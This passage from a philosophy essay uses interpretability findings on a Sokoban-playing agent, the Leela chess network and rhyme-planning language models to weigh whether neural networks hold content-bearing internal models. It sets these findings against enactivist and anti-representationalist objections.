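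A different objection is that content has no causal effect, even if the labels are accurate. Facchin mentions Largo's *Beyond Representation* (2025) as making a point like his own, that the mechanisms behind intelligence needn't be representational. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract on the same theme, distinguishes a physical state, or vehicle, from what the state is about, and denies that the second causes behaviour. A key opens a lock because of its shape, whether or not anyone thinks of it as the key to the cellar. In the same way, activations affect later activations through their numerical values, whatever they are about. The abstract concludes that researchers who probe a language model ascribe content because doing so is useful, and that even a structural resemblance to the world might play no causal role.

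The objection is right about what happens in a single forward pass, but it leaves open why the network has those weights. The cellar key has its shape because someone cut it to fit the cellar lock, and the Sokoban kernels have their values because routes that matched the floor led to rewards. On this view, the correspondence explains how the mechanism came to exist, although it has no causal effect when the mechanism runs. Largo's opponents can say that content was never supposed to have any other causal role. That may not satisfy those who want to say that an agent moved a box because of what its plan was about.

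The dispute rests on the problem of naturalising content, which means saying in purely physical terms what makes one state be about another thing. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) observes that nobody has yet done so despite enormous efforts, and quotes Ramsey's complaint that neither everyday psychology nor the theory of computation supplies the missing physical condition. Hutto and Myin regard this failure as a reason to think that basic minds have no content, since one thing can correlate with another without making a claim about it. Shea would reply that correlation, use and a history of selection are together enough. The experiments on networks can't decide between them. They show in unusual detail that all three are present in some cases, but both sides can accept that and still disagree about whether content requires anything more.

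### Denying that the networks think

An enactivist may accept all of this and still deny that a network thinks. In Stephen Downes's summary, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann hold that cognition depends on embodiment, participation and precariousness, none of which they regard as computational. A living thing has to keep itself going and can die if it gets things wrong, whereas a Sokoban agent that wedges a box in a corner loses a few points, and the loss doesn't matter to the agent.

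This reply preserves the claim that all cognition, or all basic cognition, is free of content. No inner model that researchers find in a network would be a counterexample. The reply also fits the intuition that an error has to matter to whoever makes it.

But this reply creates a problem for anti-representationalists, who have relied on artefacts from the beginning, from the governor and Brooks's robots to Facchin's robot cricket and sonar network. None of these had anything at stake. If a network that seems to contain a model is irrelevant because it is not alive, it is hard to see why the governor is not irrelevant for the same reason.

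An enactivist could say that the artefacts only showed what is possible. The governor did not have to think to show that a system can control something without representing it. That is fair, but by the same reasoning, the Sokoban agent doesn't have to think to show how a system can prepare for something absent and what sort of inner state it may use.

Representationalists don't have to say that the networks have minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière insist that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. This makes their claim about content easier to accept, but it also means that finding content in a network does not show that thinking involves content.

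Hutto and Myin are in a more awkward position than other enactivists, because they hold that content arrives only with social practices such as language. Language models are not much of a threat to this view, since one could say that whatever content they have comes from the practices of the people who wrote their training text. But the Sokoban agent has never encountered language or another agent. If its record of the walls can be false, there is content without social practice, and that counts against their theory whether or not the agent thinks. They might answer that the agent's designers supplied the standard of success by deciding what to reward. But the designers rewarded the agent for getting boxes onto targets, not for keeping a record of walls or drawing a route.

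*Rethinking intelligence* suggests an easier answer for critics of representation. It proposes to judge intelligence by how well a system performs, how complex its mechanism is and under what conditions it learns. A critic who accepts this can grant that language models have some intelligence, while adding that they need far more examples than a child does and learn less flexibly. Intelligence then no longer implies representation, so critics can deny that the networks have representations without denying that they are intelligent. But unlike the enactivist's reply, this answer makes what goes on inside the networks relevant again, because it counts them as intelligent.

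### From some systems to all

Suppose a network contains an internal model that has content and is relevant to cognition. The implications for other systems depend on which of three claims someone has in mind. Let S(x) mean that x solves a given kind of representation-hungry problem, and M(x) that x uses an internal model of it.

- Existence: ∃x (S(x) ∧ M(x)). Some system solves the problem and uses a model.
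- Sufficiency: ∀x (M(x) → S(x)). Any system that uses a model solves the problem.
- Necessity: ∀x (S(x) → M(x)). Any system that solves the problem uses a model.

One well-studied network is enough to show that a deep network can solve a representation-hungry problem with an internal model. The evidence is good for Sokoban, if a working method for extending routes and blocking impossible pushes counts as a model, and weaker for chess.

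The claim that an internal model is sufficient for success is false as it stands. The agent that kept trying to put two boxes on the same target was using its model and still failed. In thousands of puzzles, Leela found the right move and then discarded it. In steering experiments, adding a "green" feature often makes the line end in "green", but the rest of the model still has to write a sensible line that leads there. These experiments therefore show only that the feature is enough to redirect an ability the model already has.

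Many readers have taken Clark and Toribio to argue that internal representations are necessary for solving these problems. The findings support this claim least. Ablation can show that one network depends on one mechanism, as when erasing the stored contents of the path channels made the Sokoban agent fail at many levels. Even within a single network the dependence may be partial, since Leela often still ranked the right move first after researchers cut the main route for its look-ahead. Other systems may do the same job differently, as the rhyming models do. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to every agent that meets its conditions, but an agent can satisfy it without using a model.

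According to Facchin, the anti-representationalists he has in mind hold both that there are no representations in cognition and that representations play no part in the best explanations of it. One clear case of a representation would refute the first claim, but testing the second requires comparing explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues explained the agent's failure on long courses by saying that its plan fades as it gets longer, and this explanation suggested a repair that worked. An anti-representationalist can explain the same failure by saying that activity weakens each time the network copies it to another square. Both explanations predict that the same repair will work. The first explanation makes it easier to see why a fading pattern should matter to the agent, which is perhaps what the word "plan" contributes.

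The inference from networks to people is an argument from analogy whose strength depends on the problem. It is weakest where a problem has several good solutions. A transformer can look back at its input in a way that a person reciting a poem from memory cannot, so people may have to keep a rhyme in mind when Qwen does not. The analogy is stronger where the problem restricts the solutions, as the desert ant's run home does for brains and networks alike. The separately trained Sokoban networks also learned similar solutions, but their shared design may explain this just as well as the problem does.

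The findings give representationalists working models, which in 1994 their opponents had. Those were robots and governors, and Clark and Toribio could only reply that none of them dealt with a representation-hungry problem. Representationalists can now point to networks that do deal with such problems, with inner states that researchers have located, altered and in one case repaired. Anti-representationalists could respond with a network that played Sokoban as well as the present agents, if careful searches found nothing in it that matched a future route and guided its moves. That network would be their example of planning without representations, as the governor was for control.
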